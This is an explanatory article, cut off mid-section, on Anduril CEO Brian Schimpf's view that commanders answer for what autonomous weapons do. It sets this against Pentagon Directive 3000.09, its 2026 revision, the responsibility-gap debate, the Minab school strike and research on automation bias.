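# Brian Schimpf on human responsibility for lethal force in autonomous weapons

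## Who is Brian Schimpf, and what rules govern autonomous weapons in the United States?

Brian Schimpf is an engineer and the chief executive of Anduril Industries, a US company that makes drones, missiles and the software that links them. He co-founded it in 2017 and has led it since. Before that, he spent about ten years at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. He joined straight from Cornell University and became director of engineering. Autonomous weapons can pick and attack a target without further human input. Schimpf holds that machines should do much of the finding, flying and tracking in war, and that a human commander must answer for what the weapon does.

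Schimpf is less famous than his co-founder Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual-reality headset and has long supported Donald Trump. Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside Anduril*, quotes Schimpf as a "minority-opinion Democrat", and Luckey says Schimpf raised money for Joe Biden. Schimpf accepts that Anduril's products have killed people and will do so again. "I don't ever celebrate it," he told Garfinkle.

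Anduril's first product was the Sentry, a solar-powered tower with cameras and radar that monitors a stretch of border. Schimpf and a handful of engineers built it in the California desert in a few months, and US Customs and Border Protection now uses the towers. The company has since moved into weapons, including the small Bolt attack drone, the Altius drone it sent to Ukraine, the Barracuda missile, and systems that shoot down drones. In March 2026 it won a US Army contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Its revenue was $2.2 billion in 2025 and it expected $4.3 billion for 2026, but it was not yet profitable.

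The software, Lattice, grew out of the Sentry work. It combines data from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield and lets one operator direct many machines. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), Schimpf discusses why a military would want this with David George, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. He says an armed force has to find the enemy, act against it and check whether the action worked. Sensors are getting cheap enough to cover the first task, but people cannot absorb all the data or fly enough aircraft, since a Predator drone still needs someone at a joystick. Schimpf would like an operator to be able to send a team of drones to look for ships in an area and let the drones choose their routes.

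Anduril presents Lattice as a platform that also works with other companies' equipment. But *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists Lattice among the control systems that manufacturers build for their own drones, each of which adds to the fragmentation.

### The three classes of weapon

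The rules for such weapons come from Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" homing missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. The weapon's software may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. Under the directive, one particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone ordered to hit any tank of a given model that it meets is therefore not semi-autonomous, even though a person wrote the orders.

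An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Russia's V2U drone is probably the best current example. Bondar and Mande describe it as fully autonomous, but they also write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything alone, from planning a route to choosing how to strike.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They can choose targets and fire by themselves, but an operator can watch them and stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defenses work this way in their automatic mode. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, describes an overwhelmed operator who in effect tells the computer to choose its own targets and fire, because too many missiles are coming in too fast for a human to handle.

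People who argue about these weapons mostly use different terms. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can engage by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The match is a bit loose, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can approve a formation of tanks as a group, and the weapon may then attack several of them.

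The word "intended" creates a larger difficulty. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the military *intends* it to engage only what an operator has selected, whatever else it could do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can run fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of policy. Orders and settings determine how those weapons are classified. This matters for a company like Anduril, which improves its products through software. Schimpf told George that he does not want to design anything that would rule out more advanced autonomy later. Under the directive, turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one counts as a new case and normally requires approval from senior officials.

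### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012. The Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, so it revised this one in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, and partly for that reason judged it an inadequate response to the risks.

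The central requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The US government deliberately gave "appropriate" no fixed definition. In a 2018 white paper, it described the term as flexible, with a meaning that can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the particular function within a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. A weapon that then finds its own targets can still meet this requirement.

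Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Operators need an interface they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The directive also requires designers to minimize failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, because the lowest possible risk would mean never firing.

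Many autonomous weapons also need what the Pentagon calls senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, the risk to people and things that are not targets, the testing plans and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, officials check that the weapon has undergone realistic tests, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behavior. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, the approval in effect lapses and the weapon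 must go through the process again.

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, and that select only "materiel" targets (equipment, as opposed to people);
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel;
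- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and may be broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". A drone deep in enemy territory could treat almost anything nearby as a threat. Tanks also count as materiel, even though they have crews inside. The revision also extended the exemption for base defense to networks in which the weapon and the base are in different places. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, read this as making such weapons easier to develop. Errors could do serious harm, and Patriot launchers fired by mistake in 2003.

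Anduril's counter-drone systems appear to fit the base-defense exemption, provided an operator supervises them, because drones are materiel and Anduril's field teams help protect US bases. But this is an inference from the exemption's wording. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. By January 2023 officials were telling campaigners they could not comment on specific weapons, so it is hard to know how often the review has been used since.

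The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any official who conducts it. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Part of that notice may be classified.

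None of these rules bans autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and the Congressional Research Service corrects news reports that claimed otherwise. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. It defines a class of weapon that attacks without further input from an operator and sets out how officials may approve one.

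In June 2026, a defense official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that the military ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official attributed this to the directive, under which "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong about the directive, though it could be true of current practice, which outsiders cannot check. The official may also have meant only that some person decides to launch the weapon, but that is true of nearly any weapon and is not what the phrase usually means. The directive better supports the official's further claim that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, since it places duties of care and compliance with the law of war on the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon.

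### The 2026 rewrite

The official was speaking while the directive was under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers artificial intelligence across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3.

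The memorandum gives little indication of what the update should contain. The new text has to fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and a demand for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A paragraph on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but it does not cover who is answerable for a wrongful strike.

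As of early December 2026, no text of an updated directive is public. Tan was still treating it as pending on July 24, and no report of its release has surfaced since. If an updated directive exists, its changes are unknown. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any modification, so members of Congress may see it before the public does.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyze how changes might endanger American troops. He argued mostly on military grounds that hastily fielded weapons might kill US or allied soldiers, or civilians in a host country, and that the host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary could try to provoke such an incident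 by manipulating the weapon. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff working on civilian harm, and requested answers by June 26. He had heard nothing when he later spoke to NOTUS, where he stated his moral worry more directly, saying that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war.

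Horowitz, who knew the directive and had by then left government, did not share his alarm. He said he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text contained, and he thought a law centered on human decisions about force would be the better safeguard. Bondar and Mande argue that the update should go further than the present directive by counting software as an autonomous weapon once it can fuse sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike without an operator. If the Pentagon took that advice, a future version of Lattice might need separate approval from the drones it commands.

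On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also requires supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or ending an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. NOTUS found that the bill still left human judgment largely undefined. That is fair with respect to the decision to use force, because the requirements cover equipment and records but not how much a person must know or consider beforehand.

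Even so, the draft is stricter than the directive in places. It would require every covered weapon to allow supervision, which on a plain reading would put a human at least on the loop. The directive lets officials approve a weapon that operates without human supervision. The draft would also write the senior review into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

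The Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons in quantity. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine base in Quantico on September 30. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that requires the Pentagon to choose a commander by January 7, 2027 and reach an initial capability by October 1. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no legislation came. Directive 3000.09 already requires combatant commanders to use each weapon as officials approved it, and bars them from modifying one to operate outside the exemptions without specific approval.

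### How Schimpf refers to the policy

Schimpf has spoken well of the Pentagon's rules in general terms. In a statement to the Senate in December 2023, he praised its regulations and testing. In the 2025 interview, he described "the US posture" as one of keeping "humans accountable for what happens in war" and said this was how it should be, but he cited no document. There is no known public statement in which he names Directive 3000.09, discusses its definitions or comments on the 2026 rewrite.

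His summary is nonetheless closer to the directive than the defense official's was. The text covers the accountability of the people who use a weapon but does not mention a human in the loop. He was less accurate a moment later, when he told George that nobody is talking about "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies". Senior defense officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and the Pentagon has had a procedure for approving them since 2012. Schimpf may have had something more extreme in mind, such as a machine that starts and runs a war on its own. He expected a large degree of automation in ordinary operations within ten years. He said how far it should go was a matter of "policy and degree and scope", which the company would have to figure out with the military.

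## Whom does Schimpf hold responsible when an autonomous weapon kills?

Schimpf says the commander who uses an autonomous weapon is responsible when it kills. He said so most directly in January 2025. His earlier remarks were less specific and also gave other reasons for keeping people involved, some of which have little to do with blame.

### His statements from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Derek Thompson, host of the podcast *Plain English*, asked Schimpf what Anduril was for. Schimpf said that cheaper and smarter systems would free people from mechanical work, so that people could make decisions with an understanding of politics and consequences "in a way that machines are always going to be limited". He was arguing that people should decide because they are better at it. That argument would no longer hold if machines became good at judging politics, and it leaves open who is to blame when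 a person decides badly.

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Schimpf asked for rules that "delineate who will be accountable" and listed commanders, contractors and operators. The list still needs a way to divide responsibility among them.

Asked in Axios' *Anduril CEO* in July 2024 when robots alone would wage wars, Schimpf replied, "My take is never." He reasoned that wars serve political ends and work by forcing people to capitulate, so they always have a human dimension. But this answer doesn't limit what a weapon may decide, because a war in which machines did all the killing would still end when people gave in.

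Schimpf gave his clearest answer in his January 2025 interview with George. After endorsing human accountability as the US posture, he said that the commander who employs a weapon is "accountable for the impact of those weapons", and added, "I think that is the system we should have." No later public statement of his on the question has surfaced. In 2026 he admitted to Garfinkle that Anduril's products have killed people, but he was discussing the moral weight of the work and did not say who should answer for a wrongful death.

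### Why the commander?

Schimpf has not set out his reasoning at length, but the 2025 interview contains most of what an argument would need:

1. A weapon is a tool, with no aims of its own.
2. A commander chooses to use it, knowing how it behaves.
3. So the commander answers for the result.

The first step uses the wording of George, who called AI "a tool for humans" that has no objective of its own. Schimpf agreed. The second step is a reconstruction, though Schimpf did tell George that the early stages of automation should cover basic, mechanical tasks: "Make it very predictable. Don't have any surprises." He meant this as design advice, but the argument about blame also depends on predictability.

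Artillery shows why. An officer who orders a barrage does not know where each shell will land but knows roughly how widely the shells scatter. If there is a school within that distance, the officer can hold fire. An officer who fires anyway has knowingly put the children at risk and can fairly be held responsible for their deaths. If nobody knows how the shells scatter, an officer who fires is to blame for taking an unknown risk, which is a different fault, and much of the blame moves to whoever issued the guns.

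Schimpf's view does not require a person to approve each strike, and he did not promise to keep a human in the loop when he said "humans accountable". The officer in the example never sees the individual victims. By the same reasoning, a commander could send a drone to attack any armored vehicle it finds in an empty stretch of desert over the next hour, and be responsible for everything it hits. Schimpf's view therefore fits the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also allows a weapon to find its own targets.

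Software is harder to make predictable than shells. Shells scatter around the point where the gunner aimed them, while a recognition program may make the same mistake about every vehicle of a certain shape. Christian Brose, Anduril's president and chief strategy officer, told the columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2026 New York Times podcast interview that autonomous systems are "by nature very finicky" (Douthat, 2026, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*). He said they perceive the world differently in a new environment and need some retraining. A commander would therefore have to know how the weapon did in tests and whether the battlefield resembles the test range.

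Schimpf expects engineers to add "more sophistication" as trust grows. A more sophisticated weapon might make fewer mistakes overall and still be harder for an officer to predict in a given case. That would benefit civilians on balance, but it would weaken the argument for blaming the officer.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in "Killer Robots" (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible for this war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer of this risk, and they cannot control what a learning system later chooses. The commander's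 order did not determine the AI's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death.

Sparrow's argument was about weapons so autonomous that no one could foresee or control their choices, and it does not apply to an ordinary guided missile. So Sparrow and Schimpf could both be right about different weapons. They disagree about a particular weapon only if they disagree about how well its commander can predict what it will do.

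Some of Sparrow's critics appeal to command responsibility, the legal doctrine that commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Soldiers, like autonomous weapons, are unpredictable, and armies still hold officers to account for them. Marcus Schulzke argued similarly in "Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility" (2013) that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels and can do the same for a machine, assigning shares to its creators and to civilian and military superiors.

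The analogy is legally shaky. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the doctrine assumes a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. When a soldier murders a prisoner, the soldier is guilty and the officer may be too. With a machine, only the officer could be guilty. The doctrine also fits Schimpf's view poorly, because it treats the weapon as a soldier and he treats it as a tool. The simpler rule that people are responsible for the weapons they choose to use suits him better. Under that rule, a commander who launches a weapon without good reason to think it can tell soldiers from civilians has done wrong, whatever the weapon then does.

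Other replies rest on the duty to test. If nobody knows how a weapon will behave, whoever approved it was wrong to do so and can answer for the deaths. Directive 3000.09 already gives testers and senior officials such duties. Brose told Douthat that testing must show that a weapon performs its tasks "effectively, repeatedly, predictably" before operators come to trust it. The duty to test closes much of the gap, because most bad outcomes would trace back to someone who skipped a test or ignored a result.

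This does not close the whole responsibility gap. Testers, officials and commander might all do their jobs well, and the weapon might still kill a family because of a combination of light and shadow that nobody had thought to test. No one would then deserve blame. Armies accept blameless accidents with other weapons, so this alone seems a poor reason to prohibit autonomous ones. They could also hold the commander answerable regardless of fault, much as navies do with a captain whose ship runs aground while the captain is asleep. Schimpf's phrase "accountable for the impact" would cover that. But officers would then be punished for choices by the weapon that they could not foresee, which Sparrow objected to as unfair.

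### What does the maker answer for?

In 2023 Schimpf included contractors among those responsible, but in January 2025 he named only the commander. The later remark was a few sentences in a conversation, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. By "contractors" he could have meant the companies that design weapons or the civilians who help run them in the field. Anduril designs weapons and also supplies civilians to help run them.

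Still, a manufacturer benefits from a theory that holds its customer responsible for the results, and Schimpf's theory, as he states it, leaves out what only the manufacturer knows. Brose explained to Douthat that Lattice has to tell a bird from a drone and a civilian airplane from a military one, and can then direct a weapon at the target if the operator chooses. In his words, "you are literally controlling acts of violence through software". If the software labels an airliner as a bomber and the operator has no reason to doubt it, most of the fault lies with the people who built, trained or tested the software. If commanders are responsible for what they can foresee, the manufacturer has to be responsible for what it told them, including what it said about conditions in which it never tested the system.

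Brose thinks the government alone should decide how it uses a company's technology, and he does not want companies to "enact a veto." He thinks the AI company Anthropic was wrong to try to dictate uses in its dispute with the Pentagon. He says a company that cannot accept the government's authority over use should walk away, which he considers an ethically respectable choice. This is a reasonable account of who picks the wars and the targets, but it does not cover defects in the product. And if walking away is a real option, a company that stays has chosen to supply the weapon and bears some moral responsibility for the uses it could foresee.

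American courts have given victims little help against weapons makers. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and several companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, holding that the companies owed the victims no duty of care in combat.

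Schimpf believes contractors should be financially accountable. He complained to George that contracts which reimburse a company's costs and add a fixed profit "don't hold you accountable" and produce worse companies. Brose likewise says a supplier who delivers late or underperforms should bear the loss. Neither man has said what consequences a supplier should face if its software picks out the wrong people.

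Schimpf's remarks on procurement also show what kind of accountability he prefers. He told George that whenever something goes wrong, the Pentagon adds an office "to check the homework and say 'no'". He would rather give program managers full power to field equipment and hold them to account for the risks they take. He was talking about buying weapons, not choosing targets, and he has praised the Pentagon's testing. But his approach removes people who might have stopped a mistake, so it relies heavily on holding someone to account afterwards.

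### Who decides "who lives and dies"?

Schimpf said that nobody wants AI to decide who lives and dies. Sixteen months later, Brose, the president of Schimpf's company, told Douthat that he could "absolutely" imagine the United States building and using lethal autonomous weapons, and noted that Pentagon policy does not forbid them.

Schimpf says a machine sent out to hunt targets and make its own decisions would have to meet a far higher standard than one defending a base, where people may die because they react too slowly. He also expects the military to delegate more to machines inside declared areas of active hostilities, after it has warned outsiders to stay away.

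Whether this contradicts Schimpf depends on what he meant. When George replied that the fear assumes an AI with an objective "that isn't driven by us", Schimpf said, "Exactly." So he was probably rejecting a machine with goals of its own. On that reading he and Brose agree, but the remark is not very reassuring, since hardly anyone proposes such a machine, and it would still allow a drone to pick out individual soldiers inside an area a commander has drawn. But if choosing which person to attack counts as deciding who dies, Brose was describing what Schimpf said nobody wants.

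The conditions are also looser than they first appear. Brose's examples of people who can heed a warning are fishermen, merchant sailors and pilots, but the residents of a town can't leave as easily. He also doesn't regard the limits as fixed. He rejects an outright ban as unsophisticated and trusts existing law and doctrine to govern the new weapons. But he says that what people will condone "is going to change based on the circumstances", and gives the atomic bomb as an example. He leaves those decisions to elected representatives.

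Brose made his remarks about declared war zones when Douthat raised a different concern, that machines might become so fast that the human who approves their strikes is only a rubber stamp. Brose called this "highly contextual" and did not explain how such an approval could remain a real decision. Schimpf's view requires a better answer, because it makes little sense to blame officers for strikes they had no realistic chance to refuse.

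### The school in Minab

By then an American strike in Iran had made the question pressing. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Erfan (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, counted 168 children and 14 adults killed.

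The targeting system involved was the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir, Schimpf's former employer, and is not an Anduril product. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which relays the New York Times, reports that investigators believed officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated data. People, rather than an autonomous weapon, chose this target, so Minab should be an easier case for Schimpf's view than a drone that finds its own.

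Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, although newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. According to Erfan, Bloomberg later listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Both accounts can be true, because software may work as its designers intended while the people using it skip checks that it does not make.

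Speed probably made this worse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every minute and a half. Many teams work at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. In 2025 Schimpf praised Palantir's work in Ukraine for making the path from satellite image to approved target "much, much faster". He mentioned human approval as part of that process, but Minab shows that approval offers little protection when the information behind it is out of date.

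It is also hard to say whom Schimpf's rule would hold responsible. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant systems did not communicate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that the military ignored them for "expediency". If the commander saw those warnings, the rule works well and the commander should answer for the strike. If only someone lower in rank saw them, the person who employed the weapon may have been less at fault than the people who supplied the target.

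The Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on the Minab school in Iran could settle this, but the public has not seen its findings. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures going back years. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg found that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, and no release is known since. As far as the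 public record shows, no commander has been held accountable for the strike.

This counts against Schimpf's description of human accountability as the system the United States already has, but it does not refute his claim that commanders ought to answer for their weapons. An autonomous weapon might help by keeping an exact record of what it detected and why it fired. But it would also add the software's makers and testers to the people who could plausibly blame someone else.

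## Which decisions does Schimpf leave to machines, and which to people?

Schimpf would hand most of a mission to machines. People would choose the task and, when the drones are attacking, decide whether to strike. He described this most fully to George in January 2025, using the example of an operation to watch an enemy airfield, strike it and take it. An operator sends out a team of drones in waves, and whatever looks like a threat should "pop up to the human to ask to engage or not". His other example, a search for ships, fills in how the drones handle routes and losses. Together they give this division of work:

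| Stage | What the drones do | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Nothing yet | The mission, the area and the waves |
| Travel | Plan their own routes | Nothing |
| Losses | Take over the work of any drone that goes down | Nothing |
| Search | Recognize possible targets and report what seems relevant | Nothing until a report arrives |
| Engagement | Present the threat, then attack if told to | Whether to attack |

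The search gives the machine more influence than the table suggests. If the software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the operator is asked about a missile launcher. If it leaves out a parked bus because buses aren't threats, the operator may approve a strike without knowing the bus is there. In both cases, the operator would need the "much better context" that Schimpf expects AI to give people for their decisions.

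Under the Pentagon's definitions, this mission is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the drones could attack without a person's approval, even if nothing else in the table changed.

Anduril has demonstrated something similar in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes an engineer directing four uncrewed aircraft by voice. The software requested permission to intercept approaching aircraft, and the engineer replied "Authorized, commit all". The software made a second request before engaging.

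Asking the operator every time gets harder as the number of drones grows. If one operator directs 100 drones and each has a question every ten minutes, the operator gets a request every six seconds, even without an enemy attack. Schimpf says the long-run promise of AI in war is the ability to scale up operations, so the more AI achieves this, the stronger the pressure to ask less often.

### Where he accepts more automation

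Schimpf would leave the most to machines in defense against drones. He told George that the job often takes three frightened people, one on the radar, one on the camera and one on the trigger, who may have only minutes to act. He wants software to combine the sensor data, pick out the threats and suggest responses, and he then wants to "have the system just automatically carry it out from there". He also wants to put this equipment on every vehicle in the field, whose crews will have other work to do.

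It isn't clear from this whether a person has to accept the suggestion first. If so, the system is semi-autonomous. If the crew can only veto, it is operator-supervised and probably exempt from senior review. His argument that the "timelines are too short" fits the supervised version better.

The answer matters because Garfinkle reports that Lattice is set to become the backbone of nearly every major US military counter-drone program. According to an article in the Free Press, Lattice-enabled fire control could attack because of a spoofed signal, or hit a civilian vehicle whose electronic emissions cross some threshold. The risk to vehicles is lower if the system is allowed to shoot only at things in the air, but it could still hit friendly or civilian aircraft.

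In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Schimpf cites older anti-radiation weapons and shipboard defenses as precedents. Anti-radiation weapons home in on radar signals and are semi-autonomous if an operator picks the radar before launch. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, can detect and attack radars by itself, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Shipboard defenses such as the Phalanx gun are operator-supervised because they can fire automatically at incoming missiles while the crew oversees them.

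These precedents show that militaries have long let machines choose some targets, but the targets of both kinds of weapon are unusually easy to recognize. An air-defense radar emits a distinctive signal, and few harmless objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. A drone that looks for armored vehicles with a camera has to distinguish them from wrecks, decoys and tractors, sometimes in bad light. The Harpy is also a difficult precedent for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision on every attack, since it makes that decision itself.

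### Ten drones in two minutes

If ten attack drones will reach a base in two minutes and one operator must approve each shot, the operator has an average of 12 seconds to decide on each target. In practice, the operator has less time because the interceptors need time to fly.

If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can check six of the ten objects before time runs out. The other four get through, or the operator approves them without really looking.

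The operator could instead approve all ten as a group. That would leave time to ask whether this is an attack and whether any friendly aircraft are due, which may be a better use of two minutes than a hurried look at each one. But if one of the ten is a friendly drone coming home, the operator has to notice that it doesn't belong in the group. Even with group approval, the Pentagon could still class the weapon as semi-autonomous.

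With a veto, the system shoots at all ten targets unless the operator stops it. The operator can still check only six, so the system fires at the other four without review. The operator now has to look for reasons not to fire instead of reasons to fire, and an operator's distraction no longer keeps the system from shooting.

The veto may well be the best choice for a base under attack, because four drones getting through could kill many people, while four shots that nobody reviewed will mostly destroy drones. With ten vehicles on a road, however, holding fire may do little harm, and an unreviewed shot could kill a family. Schimpf did not make this comparison, but it is a better reason than speed alone for automating defense first.

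### Does the person really decide?

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to doubt it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in "Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill" (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again, unmarked, and had to decide whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgment in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

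The participants were not trained officers, and they saw the images so briefly that deferring to a supposedly competent robot was not foolish. Still, a tired operator with 12 seconds and a blurry picture is in a similar position.

Training may help. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024). Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew a lot. A short course could do harm if it gives soldiers confidence in the system without teaching them how it fails.

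Real crews have made this kind of mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery, with human approval, shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

Schimpf has no known public reply to concerns about automation bias. His closest statement is that machines will take over mechanical tasks and leave people more capacity for judgment. That could be true of a slow search for ships. But he also argues that drone defense should be automated because people under attack panic and decide badly. If he is right, their approvals under attack are unreliable too. Militaries could measure the problem by adding false targets to exercises and counting how many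 the operators approve, much as airports project images of fictional weapons onto baggage scanners. If operators approved nearly 100 percent of the false targets, that would show their approval is a formality.

### The soldier at the trigger

Another objection is that soldiers sometimes refrain from killing for reasons no one would have thought to program. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) about a girl of about five or six who walked around his sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats. The team later concluded that she had been reporting its position by radio. Scharre thinks the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it.

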